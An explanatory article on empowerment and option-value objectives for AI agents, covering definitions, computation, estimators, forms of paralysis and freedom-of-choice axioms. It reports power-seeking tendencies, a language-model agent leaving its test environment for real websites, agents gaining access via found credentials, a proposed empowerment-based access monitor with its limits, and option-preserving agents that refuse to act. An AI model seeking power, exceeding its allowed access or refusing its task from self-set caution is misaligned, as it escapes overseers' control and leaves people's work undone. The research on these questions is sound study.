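# Empowerment and option-value objectives for AI agents: definitions, behaviour and the risk of paralysis

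## What does it mean to give an agent the goal of having options?

Most artificial agents work towards a specific task, such as winning a game, reaching an exit or delivering a parcel. Option-value objectives give an agent the more general aim of keeping many possible futures within its reach. The best-known formal version is empowerment, which scores a situation by how much the agent's possible actions could influence what it later observes. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would say that it is better to own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, and they don't decide this by simulating the rest of their lives with and without it. Salge and colleagues think that the preferences for being rich over poor, healthy over sick and free over imprisoned share the same element, which they call preparedness, and they offer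 empowerment as a way to measure it.

A corkscrew is good to have because there may one day be a bottle to open. An agent that scores itself only on its options has no such further purpose, so it may keep them open forever without using any. This worry is usually called paralysis, and the main question about option-value objectives is whether they really lead to it.

### Decisions and information

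Nearly all of this work models the agent and its world as a Markov decision process. Suppose a small robot carries parcels around an office building. A *state* is a full description of the current situation, such as the robot being in the corridor with a parcel and half its battery left. An *action* is something the robot can do in one step, such as rolling into the next room. A *reward* is a number the robot receives after acting, say 1 for each delivered parcel and 0 otherwise. A *Markov decision process* consists of the states, actions and rewards, together with the probability of each next state given the current state and action. For example, rolling forward might work 95 times in 100, with the wheels slipping the other 5. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so it doesn't matter how the robot came to be in the corridor. The robot's *policy*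 is the rule by which it picks an action in each state, which might include heading for the charger whenever the battery is below a fifth.

Rewards that come later usually count for less. The *discount factor*, written $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. A delivery worth 1 that is fifty steps ahead is worth about 0.6 now if $\gamma$ is 0.99, and about 0.005 if $\gamma$ is 0.9. The *horizon*, written $n$, is cruder. It is the number of steps ahead over which we count options, and we ignore everything past it. With a horizon of three, we would ignore a store room four steps away.

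The robot can also do nothing for a step, an action called the *no-op*. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define it as having the same effect as turning the agent off for that step. The world still changes during that step, for example when the lift leaves while the robot sits in the corridor.

The other half of the vocabulary comes from information theory. *Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits and is defined as $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among eight equally likely rooms has 3 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits. *Mutual information* measures how much learning one variable reduces your uncertainty about another, on average. It is defined as $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$, where $H(Y|X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once you know $X$. Suppose someone sets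 a light switch to on or off with equal probability. If the lamp always matches the switch, seeing the lamp gives 1 bit of information about the switch. If the lamp matches it nine times in ten, seeing the lamp gives about 0.53 bits, and with the wire cut it gives 0 bits.

Empowerment applies this measure to an agent's actions and its later observations. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv explain the intuition in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, one of two 2005 papers that introduced the term. An agent with a hundred different actions that all lead to the same observation has no control over the world, so its empowerment is zero bits. Empowerment rises to one bit when the agent can reliably force the world into either of two states and tell them apart, because it then has two futures to choose from.

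### Options as a means and options as an end

An agent can value options *instrumentally*, because they can be useful for goals it does not yet have or know about, or *terminally*, because having them is itself the goal.

A small calculation shows how much these differ. Suppose the robot holds a parcel for one of two equally likely addresses and will learn tomorrow which is right. A correct delivery is worth 10, a wrong one is worth nothing, and the robot gets only one attempt. If it commits today, it can expect 5. If it waits, it can expect 10, ignoring discounting. The option value of waiting is the value of being able to choose later minus the value of the best choice made now, which here is 5. Once the robot learns the address tomorrow, the option value falls to zero and the robot should set off.

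Now suppose a robot's only goal is to keep as many addresses reachable as possible. Before it learns which address is right, it can reach two, which is 1 bit. It still has 1 bit afterwards, because learning the right address does not change which addresses are reachable. Delivering the parcel would leave it with 0 bits, so it never has a reason to deliver. Whether option-value objectives lead to paralysis depends largely on whether the agent values options instrumentally or terminally, because only an instrumental value determines when the agent should stop waiting.

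Designers mostly value options as a means to something else, even when they build an agent that pursues options as an end in itself, and this makes the matter confusing. Salge and colleagues present empowerment as a stand-in for preparedness, and preparedness as a stand-in for an organism's future fitness. That is a reasonable argument for building such an agent, but the agent's objective includes only empowerment and makes no reference to fitness.

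Agents with ordinary rewards can also come to favour open options as a means to those rewards. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives conditions under which keeping options open tends to be optimal across many different reward functions. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) propose the reverse, that an animal eats in order to keep moving and acting in varied ways.

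A similar issue arises with claims about people. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an online essay, traces human desires for knowledge, status, fun and other things back to empowerment, either as means to it or forms of it. It makes an exception for sexual attraction, without which organisms would never mate. This may well explain why evolution produced these drives, but it seems doubtful as a description of what people want. Someone who wants to have fun wants the fun itself, and an assistant that provided only more opportunities for it would have misunderstood what they wanted.

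### Why researchers wanted such an objective

The goal of having options was originally attractive as a way to avoid writing a new objective for every task. Klyubin and colleagues complain that designers have to build and tweak utility functions case by case. Even simple tasks can be awkward to specify. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner, whose designer might reward the weight of the dust, its volume, energy efficiency, or some weighted mixture of them. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) observe that the sugar around a bacterium, the rank of a chimpanzee and the money in a person's bank account all measure how much the bacterium, chimpanzee or person can do. Othello players use a similar measure called mobility, the number of moves open to a player. A single measure that covered all of these would need no knowledge of the task, and an agent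 could compute it using only information about its own surroundings.

The 2005 paper sums up its advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." The first clause makes option value a tie-breaker between choices that are otherwise equally good. If an agent has no other goal, option value determines all of its choices.

Another attraction of this goal was that it could give an agent feedback when rewards are rare. An agent that learns by trial and error needs rewards to learn from, and some environments provide very few. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give the example of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player moves between rooms and scores only by finding an object or reaching an exit, so an agent that presses buttons at random almost never gets a reward to learn from. Designers can add intermediate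 rewards by hand, but this takes expertise and often goes wrong. For instance, to reward a robot for each step nearer its destination, the designer must already know the shortest path, which the robot was meant to find.

This is why researchers are interested in *intrinsic motivation*, a reward that the agent generates from its own interaction with the world. Aubret and colleagues compare it to a student doing mathematics homework out of interest rather than for a grade. In evolution, death is likewise a late and uninformative signal, and Klyubin and colleagues suggest that organisms might need a more immediate guide.

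Empowerment fits this role less well than curiosity does. Salge and colleagues say that it is not a method for exploring. It identifies preferred states once the agent knows how its local world works, and an agent that has plenty of control but knows little about the environment still does well by this measure.

The third attraction, and the one most relevant to safety, is that such an objective might guide an agent that does not know what a person wants. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) imagine a factory robot whose designers have given it a slightly wrong reward. They can correct the reward when they notice the mistake, but this won't help if the robot has already broken an expensive machine. Because the factory could use that machine to make many sorts of widget, it is useful for many objectives, probably including the correct one. So a robot that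 protects its ability to pursue arbitrary objectives will often protect its ability to pursue the correct one, without knowing which that is. This argument is purely instrumental, and it depends on the objectives having enough in common.

The obvious alternative is to guess what the person wants, but the guess may be wrong. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that operates four doors. The person is heading for door C, but the robot infers B. A robot that tried to increase the person's choices would instead open both B and C. Opening the other two would add no choices, since one is too small for the person and the other leads to the same place as C. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go further and avoid relying on knowledge of people's actual goals at all, because those goals change and observers cannot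 reliably identify them.

### Three designs

These motives have produced three kinds of agent, which differ in whose options count and in whether the agent has anything else to do.

An agent can maximise its own options as an end in itself, without being given a task. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) describes empowerment as encouraging the agent to choose actions that "maximize its influence over future observations." The simplest version looks one step ahead and takes the action whose expected next state has the highest empowerment.

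Or an agent can have an ordinary task and pay a penalty for losing options along the way. Krakovna and colleagues motivate this design with two examples. In one, an agent crosses a room and there is a vase on the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette, which means breaking eggs. Both acts are irreversible, but only the vase is avoidable. A flat ban on irreversible acts would save the vase and also rule out the omelette, however large the reward for making it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore subtract a cost at every step:

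$$\text{total reward} = \text{task reward} - \beta \times \text{deviation from a baseline}$$

The baseline is a comparison state, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, and $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for deviating from it. Their own measure of deviation is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach other states. With a suitable $\beta$, the agent walks round the vase but still breaks the eggs. Turner and colleagues use the same structure but measure the deviation by how much an action changes the agent's ability to earn a set of other rewards.

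In the remaining design, the agent aims to increase someone else's options, normally a human's. Du and colleagues describe a person who wants to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, or it could clear a path and let them choose where to walk. The goal of increasing the person's options favours clearing the path. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to programming assistants built on language models. The assistant fills in the predictable code and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make.

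This last design differs from the penalty, although both protect options in the hope of serving unknown goals. Heitzig and Potham point out that existing penalties measure the loss of options from the agent's own perspective. A robot that can leave by the window would therefore incur no penalty for locking the door, even if this trapped a person inside. Human empowerment also has the robot treat the person's options as an end, while the person, who has goals, can treat them as a means and give some up to reach those goals, provided that the robot allows it.

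### Four forms of paralysis

"Paralysis" has several meanings in this area. With option-value objectives, it comes from the agent's goal, so better planning does not cure it and might make it worse. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) uses the word for a different problem, in which a robot with a good goal but a bad planner keeps evaluating two nearly equal routes and never takes a step. The paralysis that comes from the goal takes four forms.

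*Settling* occurs when an agent reaches a state with many options and stays there. Empowerment allows this because it counts only potential influence. As Salge and colleagues explain, the agent calculates how it could affect the world but need not act on those possibilities. A settled agent may still appear active. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that keeps flipping a switch with a great many settings because the switch is easy to control and responds predictably.

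*Indifference* occurs when all states score the same, so the objective gives the agent no reason to prefer any action. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent powerful enough to reach every state from every other finds none better than the rest. It then stands still or wanders, depending on how its programmer told it to break ties. From outside it can look like a settled agent, but if both were pushed, only the settled agent would try to return to its favoured spot.

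*Refusal to commit* occurs when an agent never takes an irreversible option because doing so would leave it with fewer options. An example is the robot that keeps its parcel after learning the address, though it may still move around. Salge and colleagues warn that an empowerment-maximising algorithm will not seek out a goal state that somebody desires if that state is not itself highly empowered.

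*Penalty-driven inaction* occurs when an agent has a task but does nothing, because the penalty for lost options outweighs the reward for every useful action. Designers favour the no-op when they measure the penalty against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, since doing nothing then has zero penalty. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent that was supposed to make an omelette does nothing.

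## How is empowerment defined and computed?

A communications engineer rates a telephone line by how much information it could carry, whatever people happen to say on it. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed rating agents in the same way. They treated an agent's actions as the message sent, its later observation as the message received, and the world in between as the line. The agent's empowerment is the capacity of that line, in bits:

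$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,O_n)$$

Here $A_1,\dots,A_n$ are the agent's next $n$ actions, $O_n$ is what it observes just after the last of them, and $I$ is the mutual information between the two. The world fixes how likely each observation is after each sequence of actions. What remains free is $p$, the probability with which the agent would choose each sequence, and the maximum is over every possible $p$. If $a$ stands for a whole sequence, the formula written out in full is

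$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a)} \sum_{a,o} p(a)\,p(o|a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(o|a)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,p(o|a')}$$

The fraction compares how likely an observation is after one action sequence with how likely it is on average over all sequences. If the agent's actions make no difference, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm and the agent's empowerment are both 0.

Mutual information is the difference between two entropies, here $H(O) - H(O|A)$. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, interprets this as the variety of the agent's observations minus the unpredictability that remains once we know its actions. If every button on a remote control brings up random static, the screen can show an enormous variety of patterns, but knowing which button was pressed does not help to predict the pattern, so the two terms are equal and their difference is 0 bits. A remote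 with eight buttons that reliably select eight different channels gives 3 bits.

Only differences that the agent can observe count towards empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. These are the same action if the agent sees only which page is open afterwards, but two different actions if it also feels its hands move.

The definition also requires causation, which mutual information alone does not. If someone takes an umbrella whenever the sky is dark, their choice carries information about whether it will rain but does not cause the rain. To exclude such cases, Klyubin and colleagues choose the actions at random, independently of everything else. They compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, its body. If the person took the umbrella at random, their choice would carry no information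 about the rain, so the rain would add nothing to their empowerment.

An agent's options also depend on where it is, so researchers usually compute a separate value $\mathfrak{E}_n(s)$ for each starting state $s$, using the probabilities $p(o|a,s)$ that hold there. The results can differ greatly from a single calculation that averages over states. Suppose half the rooms in a building have their light switches wired upside down. An agent that doesn't know which kind of room it is in has 0 bits of empowerment over the lamp, because "up" and "down" each turn it on half the time. Knowing the kind of room raises this to 1 bit. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that knowing more about the current state can raise average empowerment but never lower it. An agent can therefore gain options just by finding out where it is.

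### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions leads to exactly one observation. Nothing remains uncertain once we know the actions, so $H(O|A) = 0$ and empowerment is simply the largest possible value of $H(O)$. Entropy is largest when all outcomes are equally likely. The agent can achieve this by picking one sequence for each outcome it can reach and choosing among those sequences with equal probability. If it can reach $N$ outcomes, then

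$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N}\log_2\frac{1}{N} = \log_2 N$$

So in a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach in $n$ steps.

For example, an agent might be in a corridor of five cells. It observes its own position and can move left, move right or stay. If it walks into a wall, it remains where it is.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
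|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells reachable in 1 step | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Empowerment, horizon 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1 |
| Cells reachable in 2 steps | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Empowerment, horizon 2 | 1.58 | 2 | 2.32 | 2 | 1.58 |

At horizon 1 the agent can tell only whether it is next to a wall. At horizon 2 the middle cell scores highest, because from there the agent can reach the whole corridor. (From horizon 4 onwards it can do so from any cell, and the differences vanish.)

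Empowerment depends on the number of different end states the agent can reach, which is often much smaller than the number of action sequences. For example, going left and then right ends in the same cell as staying put twice. Klyubin and colleagues calculate this for an endless square grid on which the agent can stay or move in four directions. After $n$ steps it can be in any of $2n^2+2n+1$ cells. Five steps allow 3,125 action sequences but only 61 end cells, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits.

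### Looking before acting

The definition so far describes *open-loop* empowerment, in which the agent commits to all $n$ actions in advance. In *closed-loop* empowerment, later actions can depend on what the agent observes along the way.

Feedback during the action sequence can change empowerment a great deal. Suppose a robot is approaching a door that has one of four locks, all equally likely. It carries the four matching keys but has time to try only one, and afterwards it observes only whether it is inside or outside. If it has to choose the key in advance, the key works one time in four and the robot's empowerment is about 0.14 bits. If it can look at the lock first, it can choose whether to end up inside or outside, and its empowerment is 1 bit. Even so, Salge and colleagues expect feedback to make little difference in most scenarios and to add a lot of computation, and most early results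 are open-loop.

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, set out a definition general enough for both versions. They build on a 2011 thesis by Philippe Capdepuy, who replaced mutual information with *directed information*:

$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};\,O_i \mid O_{1:i-1})$$

Each term measures how much the actions up to step $i$ reveal about the observation at step $i$, beyond what the earlier observations already revealed. Information that flows the other way, from observations to actions, does not count. Abel and colleagues extend this to any stretch of actions, from step $a$ to step $b$, and any stretch of observations, from step $c$ to step $d$:

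$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} I(A_{a:b} \to O_{c:d})$$

$\Lambda$ is the set of agents over which we take the maximum. It might contain every possible agent, or only those with a certain body, memory or computing budget. If it contains a single agent, the formula gives the influence this agent actually has rather than the influence it could have.

Abel and colleagues say that their formula reduces to the 2005 definition when $\Lambda$ contains only open-loop agents. This is true if the agent's observation includes everything it saw on the way, a variant allowed in the 2005 work, but not if only the final observation counts. In the corridor, an agent that starts in the middle can take nine different two-step paths, which gives 3.17 bits, but it can end in only five cells, which gives 2.32 bits. Two published values for "empowerment" may therefore differ because one includes the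 route.

They define *plasticity* as the influence of an agent's observations on its actions, which is empowerment with the roles of agent and environment swapped. Their main result is that an agent cannot have the maximum of both over the same period. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse has the most empowerment there but nothing to learn from the light.

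### Noise and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

When actions can fail, counting the reachable states is not enough. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and each action succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise has the opposite effect. If the agent chooses the two equally often, the calculation is the same as for the lamp that matches its switch nine times in ten, and the mutual information is again 0.53 bits (1 bit of variety minus 0.47 bits of remaining uncertainty). If it went left 80 per cent of the time, its observations would vary less and the mutual information would be only 0.36 bits. By symmetry, equal probabilities maximise the mutual information, so the agent's empowerment is 0.53 bits, compared with the 1 bit given by counting reachable states.

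Without such symmetry we have to search for the best probabilities. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which two information theorists published independently in 1972. Salge and colleagues describe how to apply it to empowerment:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability, $p_0(a)$. Any other starting values will do, provided that none of them is zero, since the algorithm can never raise a probability from zero.
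2. For each sequence, compute how distinctive its outcomes are compared with the current average:
$$d_k(a) = \sum_o p(o|a,s)\log_2\frac{p(o|a,s)}{\sum_{a'}p(o|a',s)\,p_k(a')}$$
3. Average these values to get the current estimate of empowerment, $\sum_a p_k(a)\,d_k(a)$.
4. Multiply the probability of each sequence by $2^{d_k(a)}$, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate barely changes.

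For example, an agent can stay, which always works, or jump to a ledge, which works half the time and otherwise leaves it where it was. The algorithm starts by giving each action a probability of 0.5, so the agent ends up on the ledge a quarter of the time. Staying has $d = \log_2(1/0.75) = 0.415$. Jumping has $d = 0.5\log_2(0.5/0.25) + 0.5\log_2(0.5/0.75) = 0.208$, which is lower because a failed jump leaves the agent in the same place as staying. The first estimate of empowerment is the average of the two, 0.311 bits. Multiplying the probabilities by $2^{0.415}$ and $2^{0.208}$ and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.536 for staying and 0.464 for jumping. The next two estimates are 0.317 and 0.320, and the algorithm converges to 0.322 bits, with a probability of 0.6 for staying and 0.4 for jumping. At that point $d$ is 0.322 for both actions, so shifting probability between them can't increase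 the estimate.

In a deterministic world, the algorithm finishes after one update from equal probabilities. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) shows that this update weights each sequence by one over the number of sequences with the same ending. From the middle of the corridor, three of the nine two-step sequences end back in the middle, so each gets a third of the weight of "left, left", the only sequence that reaches the far left cell. All five cells are then equally likely, and the result is again $\log_2 5$.

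### From a score to behaviour

The algorithm produces an empowerment value and a probability for each action sequence. An agent that seeks empowerment uses these probabilities to calculate the value, but acts on a different distribution, as Salge and colleagues point out. Klyubin and colleagues describe the probabilities as the distribution the agent "should follow" to put as much information as possible into its sensors. That is correct for an agent whose aim is to send itself information, but an empowerment-seeking agent aims to be in a state from which it *could* send a lot. The agent in the middle of the corridor scores 2.32 bits because it could go to any of the five cells, and it keeps this score even if it never goes to any of them.

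Turning the score into behaviour therefore takes another rule. The simplest is the one-step rule already mentioned, known as greedy empowerment maximisation:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\mathfrak{E}_n(s')$$

At horizon 2, an agent starting at the left end of the corridor would raise its empowerment from 1.58 to 2 and then to 2.32 bits. After that, its best action is to stay.

Alternatively, the agent can treat the empowerment of each state as a reward and maximise the discounted sum over time, which Mohamed and Rezende call a natural enhancement of the greedy rule. The value of a state is then

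$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\left[\mathfrak{E}_n(s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

The two rules differ when the agent has to pass through a state with low empowerment to reach one with more. For example, a room might have an empowerment of 2 bits, a narrow passage 1 bit and a hall 3 bits. A greedy agent in the room never enters the passage. An agent that sums its rewards with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ does, because staying in the room is worth $2/(1-0.9) = 20$ and going through the passage is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 3/(1-0.9) = 28$. It makes the same choice whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5. It then stays in the hall, so summing empowerment over time changes where the agent settles but doesn't stop it from settling.

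Another version rewards the agent for influence it actually exerts. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, restate an equation from 2019 by Felix Leibfried and colleagues, which can also include an ordinary task reward. Without the task reward and the weights, it is

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi,q}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{q(a|s',s)}{\pi(a|s)} + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

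Here $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the agent's policy gives to action $a$, and $q(a|s',s)$ is the probability we would give to that action after seeing where it led. The agent's reward is high when its actions are hard to predict beforehand and easy to recognise afterwards. If it always takes the same action, both probabilities are 1 and the reward is zero. The agent therefore gets no reward for just having options available. It has to keep varying what it does, although it could do so in one place forever.

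Lucas and Precup use a world with two states and two actions to show how accounting for future steps changes an information-maximizing policy. In one state the agent's actions have little effect, and in the other they determine whether it stays or leaves. Choosing both actions equally often in the controllable state would give the most information per step. But when Lucas and Precup searched for the policy with the highest flow of information from actions to states over time, the best one stayed in the controllable state with probability 2/3 and left with probability 1/3. This policy gives slightly less information at each step there, but the agent spends more time where its actions matter.

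One-step scores can also add up to less than the score for a longer horizon. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which an agent makes two binary choices. It observes nothing new after the first, and after the second it observes whether the two choices differed. If it chooses at random and does not remember its first choice, neither choice alone carries any information about the result. The one-step scores therefore add up to 0 bits, while the two-step score is 1 bit. The same happens in any situation that works like a combination lock, so an agent with a short horizon would assign it no value.

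### Estimating empowerment in larger worlds

The amount of computation grows quickly with the horizon because the algorithm has to consider every sequence of actions. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences at horizon 5 and nearly 10 million at horizon 10. Mohamed and Rezende give the complexity as on the order of $N^K S^2$ for $N$ actions, horizon $K$ and $S$ states. The number of states can be even larger than the number of sequences. For example, if the agent sees a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels, there are $2^{400}$ possible images. In a small deterministic world, a programmer can avoid listing every sequence by marking which cells are reachable after one step, then after two, and so on, but this doesn't work when there is noise.

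With continuous actions, empowerment can be infinite. An agent that could set a dial to any real number and read it back perfectly could send itself unlimited information. Salge and colleagues therefore add noise and limit the power of the actions. In the simplest case, where the observation equals the action plus Gaussian noise, the capacity is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + P/N)$, where $P$ is the power of the action and $N$ is the power of the noise. If the action has three times the power of the noise, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. The result depends on how much noise the designer assumes, a choice that doesn't arise in a deterministic grid.

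*Variational* estimators avoid the enumeration by splitting the mutual information the other way round, as $I(A;O) = H(A) - H(A|O)$. This is the variety of the agent's actions minus the uncertainty about which of them it took, given the result. Mohamed and Rezende train a neural network, $q$, to predict the action sequence from the starting state and the final state. They then have

$$I(A;S'|s) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(a|s',s) - \log \omega(a|s)\right]$$

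where $\omega$ gives the probabilities of the sequences that the agent tries out. Training alternates between improving the predictions and shifting $\omega$ towards sequences that the network can recognise from their results. Nobody has to list the sequences or know the transition probabilities, because the agent only needs samples of what happened when it acted.

The expression is a lower bound because imperfect predictions can only reduce its value. In the earlier example of an agent whose moves succeed nine times in ten, a network that assigns a probability of 0.9 to "chose left" when the agent ends up on the left yields the correct 0.53 bits. A network that assigns only 0.6 yields 0.20 bits.

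Mohamed and Rezende tested the method by comparing its estimates, made from pixel images alone, with exact values at horizon 5 in rooms of at most 400 states. The estimates and the exact values were highest in the same state, for example the centre of a large room, and in a world of two rooms the estimates explained 90 per cent of the variation in the exact values ($R^2 = 0.90$). This is encouraging, but it comes from worlds small enough for exact values to be computed. An agent chooses between states by comparing their scores, so if the bound is looser in some states than in others, the agent may prefer a state only because the network predicts well there.

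*Contrastive* estimators train a network to pick out the observation that really followed a given state and action from $N$ candidates, the rest of which come from elsewhere in the data. The better the network does this, the more information the action must carry about what follows. In the most common version, InfoNCE, the mutual information is at least $\log N$ minus the network's average loss. The estimate therefore cannot exceed $\log N$, which is 6 bits for 64 candidates.

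*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* explains that if the wrong answers come from all over the data, the network can often succeed using the current state alone. An agent in a kitchen, for example, will usually still be in the kitchen at the next step, whatever it does. The estimate would then include $I(S;S')$, the information that the current state carries about the next one, and the agent would be rewarded for being somewhere predictable.

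### Language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, adapt the contrastive method to agents that read and write text. They wanted to measure an agent's general ability without people having to write and score tasks. Their algorithm, EELMA, works from records of what an agent saw and did. It converts the text into vectors, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" get similar vectors. One score measures how well the current observation and action together predict a later observation, and another measures how well the current observation alone predicts it. Subtracting the second score from the first leaves what the action adds to the prediction, which removes the kitchen problem.

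What they measure differs from empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it. Their *effective empowerment* is

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\left[I(a_t;\,s_* \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's actual policy and $s_*$ is the state a random number of steps later, with nearer states more likely. There is no maximum in this formula. It measures the influence the agent has when it behaves as it does, so two agents in the same world can have different scores.

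Song and colleagues first checked EELMA in two text games where they could compute the true values: a 5-by-5 grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three rods. Across the states of these games, the rank correlation between estimated and true values was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means an identical ranking. When they paraphrased the observations, EELMA was off by 0.05 bits in the grid and 0.13 in the puzzle, while a method that counts distinct texts was off by 0.30 and 0.44.

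Song and colleagues then tested the agents without instructions to reason step by step before acting. Effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle, and average reward fell as well. The games and the available actions were the same, so the agents' empowerment in the original sense had not changed, but they made less use of it. Song and colleagues also computed the channel capacity of the games and found that the agents fell further short of it in games with more boxes or disks.

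The results were less consistent in realistic settings. An experiment in WebArena, a test of web browsing, compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four kinds of site. Effective empowerment tracked reward closely on three of them, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. There was no relationship on the shopping site, perhaps because the difficulty there was reasoning about prices rather than navigation. With all sites pooled, the correlation was only 0.39. Qwen had high effective empowerment on the Reddit tasks but did badly at them. In 40 per cent of its attempts, it left the test environment for external websites such as the real Reddit, where it could reach many states unrelated to the task.

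The customer-service test τ-bench produced another false positive. On airline tasks, three sizes of Qwen2.5 scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, in the same order as their rewards. On retail tasks, where they succeeded only 3 to 7 per cent of the time, the order reversed. The smaller models kept inventing invalid commands, and each command returned a different error message. This counts as influence because the action determines what the agent sees next. It is hard to call this a flaw in the estimator, because the definition counts any distinguishable outcome, useful or not.

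The last experiment is more relevant to safety. Song and colleagues changed a shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before it could do its task. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid credentials and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones, although the estimator had no information that logging in was important. They suggest using such jumps to detect when an agent gains more access than it should have. True empowerment can't be negative, so the −0.09 is an estimation error, a third the size of the signal. A monitor based on these estimates might detect logins on average over many attempts but would be much less reliable on a single one.

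## Which options should count, and how much?

Empowerment gives trivial options, such as the error messages that the Qwen models kept provoking, the same weight as important ones. An agent that can reliably produce any of eight error messages has 3 bits of empowerment, the same as an agent that can reliably enter any of eight careers. A robot that can arrange three books on a shelf has six states to choose from, while a robot at a crossroads has four. The first robot scores higher, though few people would say that it has more choice.

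Economists faced the same problem when they tried to measure how free a person is. They use the word *menu* for the set of options from which a person will pick one. They developed both an argument for counting options and the main alternative, which values a menu by how useful its options could turn out to be.

### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible conditions leave only one way to rank menus by freedom, which is to count the options. They call this principle "naive" themselves. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, states the conditions as follows:

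- *Anonymity*: all menus with a single option offer the same freedom, whatever the option is.
- *Strict monotonicity*: a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- *Independence*: adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, does not change which one ranks higher.

The ranking must also be transitive, meaning that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.

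A commuter's options show why counting follows. By anonymity, a menu with only a train ranks equal to a menu with only a car. Adding a bicycle to both keeps them equal, so {train, bicycle} ranks equal to {car, bicycle}. Similarly, {car, bicycle} ranks equal to {car, ferry}. By transitivity, {train, bicycle} then ranks equal to {car, ferry}, although the two menus share nothing. Repeating these steps shows that all menus of the same size rank equally. Larger menus rank higher because {train, bicycle} beats {train} by monotonicity, and adding a car to both shows that a menu of three beats a menu of two, so the ranking depends only on size.

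In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes, so it ranks states exactly as Pattanaik and Xu would rank the menus of those outcomes. Any objection to their axioms therefore also applies to empowerment.

The standard objection concerns nearly identical options. Suppose one commuter can take a train or a red bus, and another can take a red bus or a blue bus on the same route. By anonymity, having only the train offers as much freedom as having only the blue bus. Adding the red bus to both makes the two commuters equally free, although the second can only go by bus. Painting some of the buses a third colour would also count as increasing everyone's freedom.

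One response is to measure how much the options differ instead of how many there are. Foster mentions a 1993 proposal of this kind by Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert, based on the options' characteristics. Under such a measure, a second bus that differs only in colour adds little, but someone has to decide which characteristics matter. In empowerment, the agent's sensors determine which ones count, so the two buses are one option for a colour-blind agent and two for an agent with colour vision.

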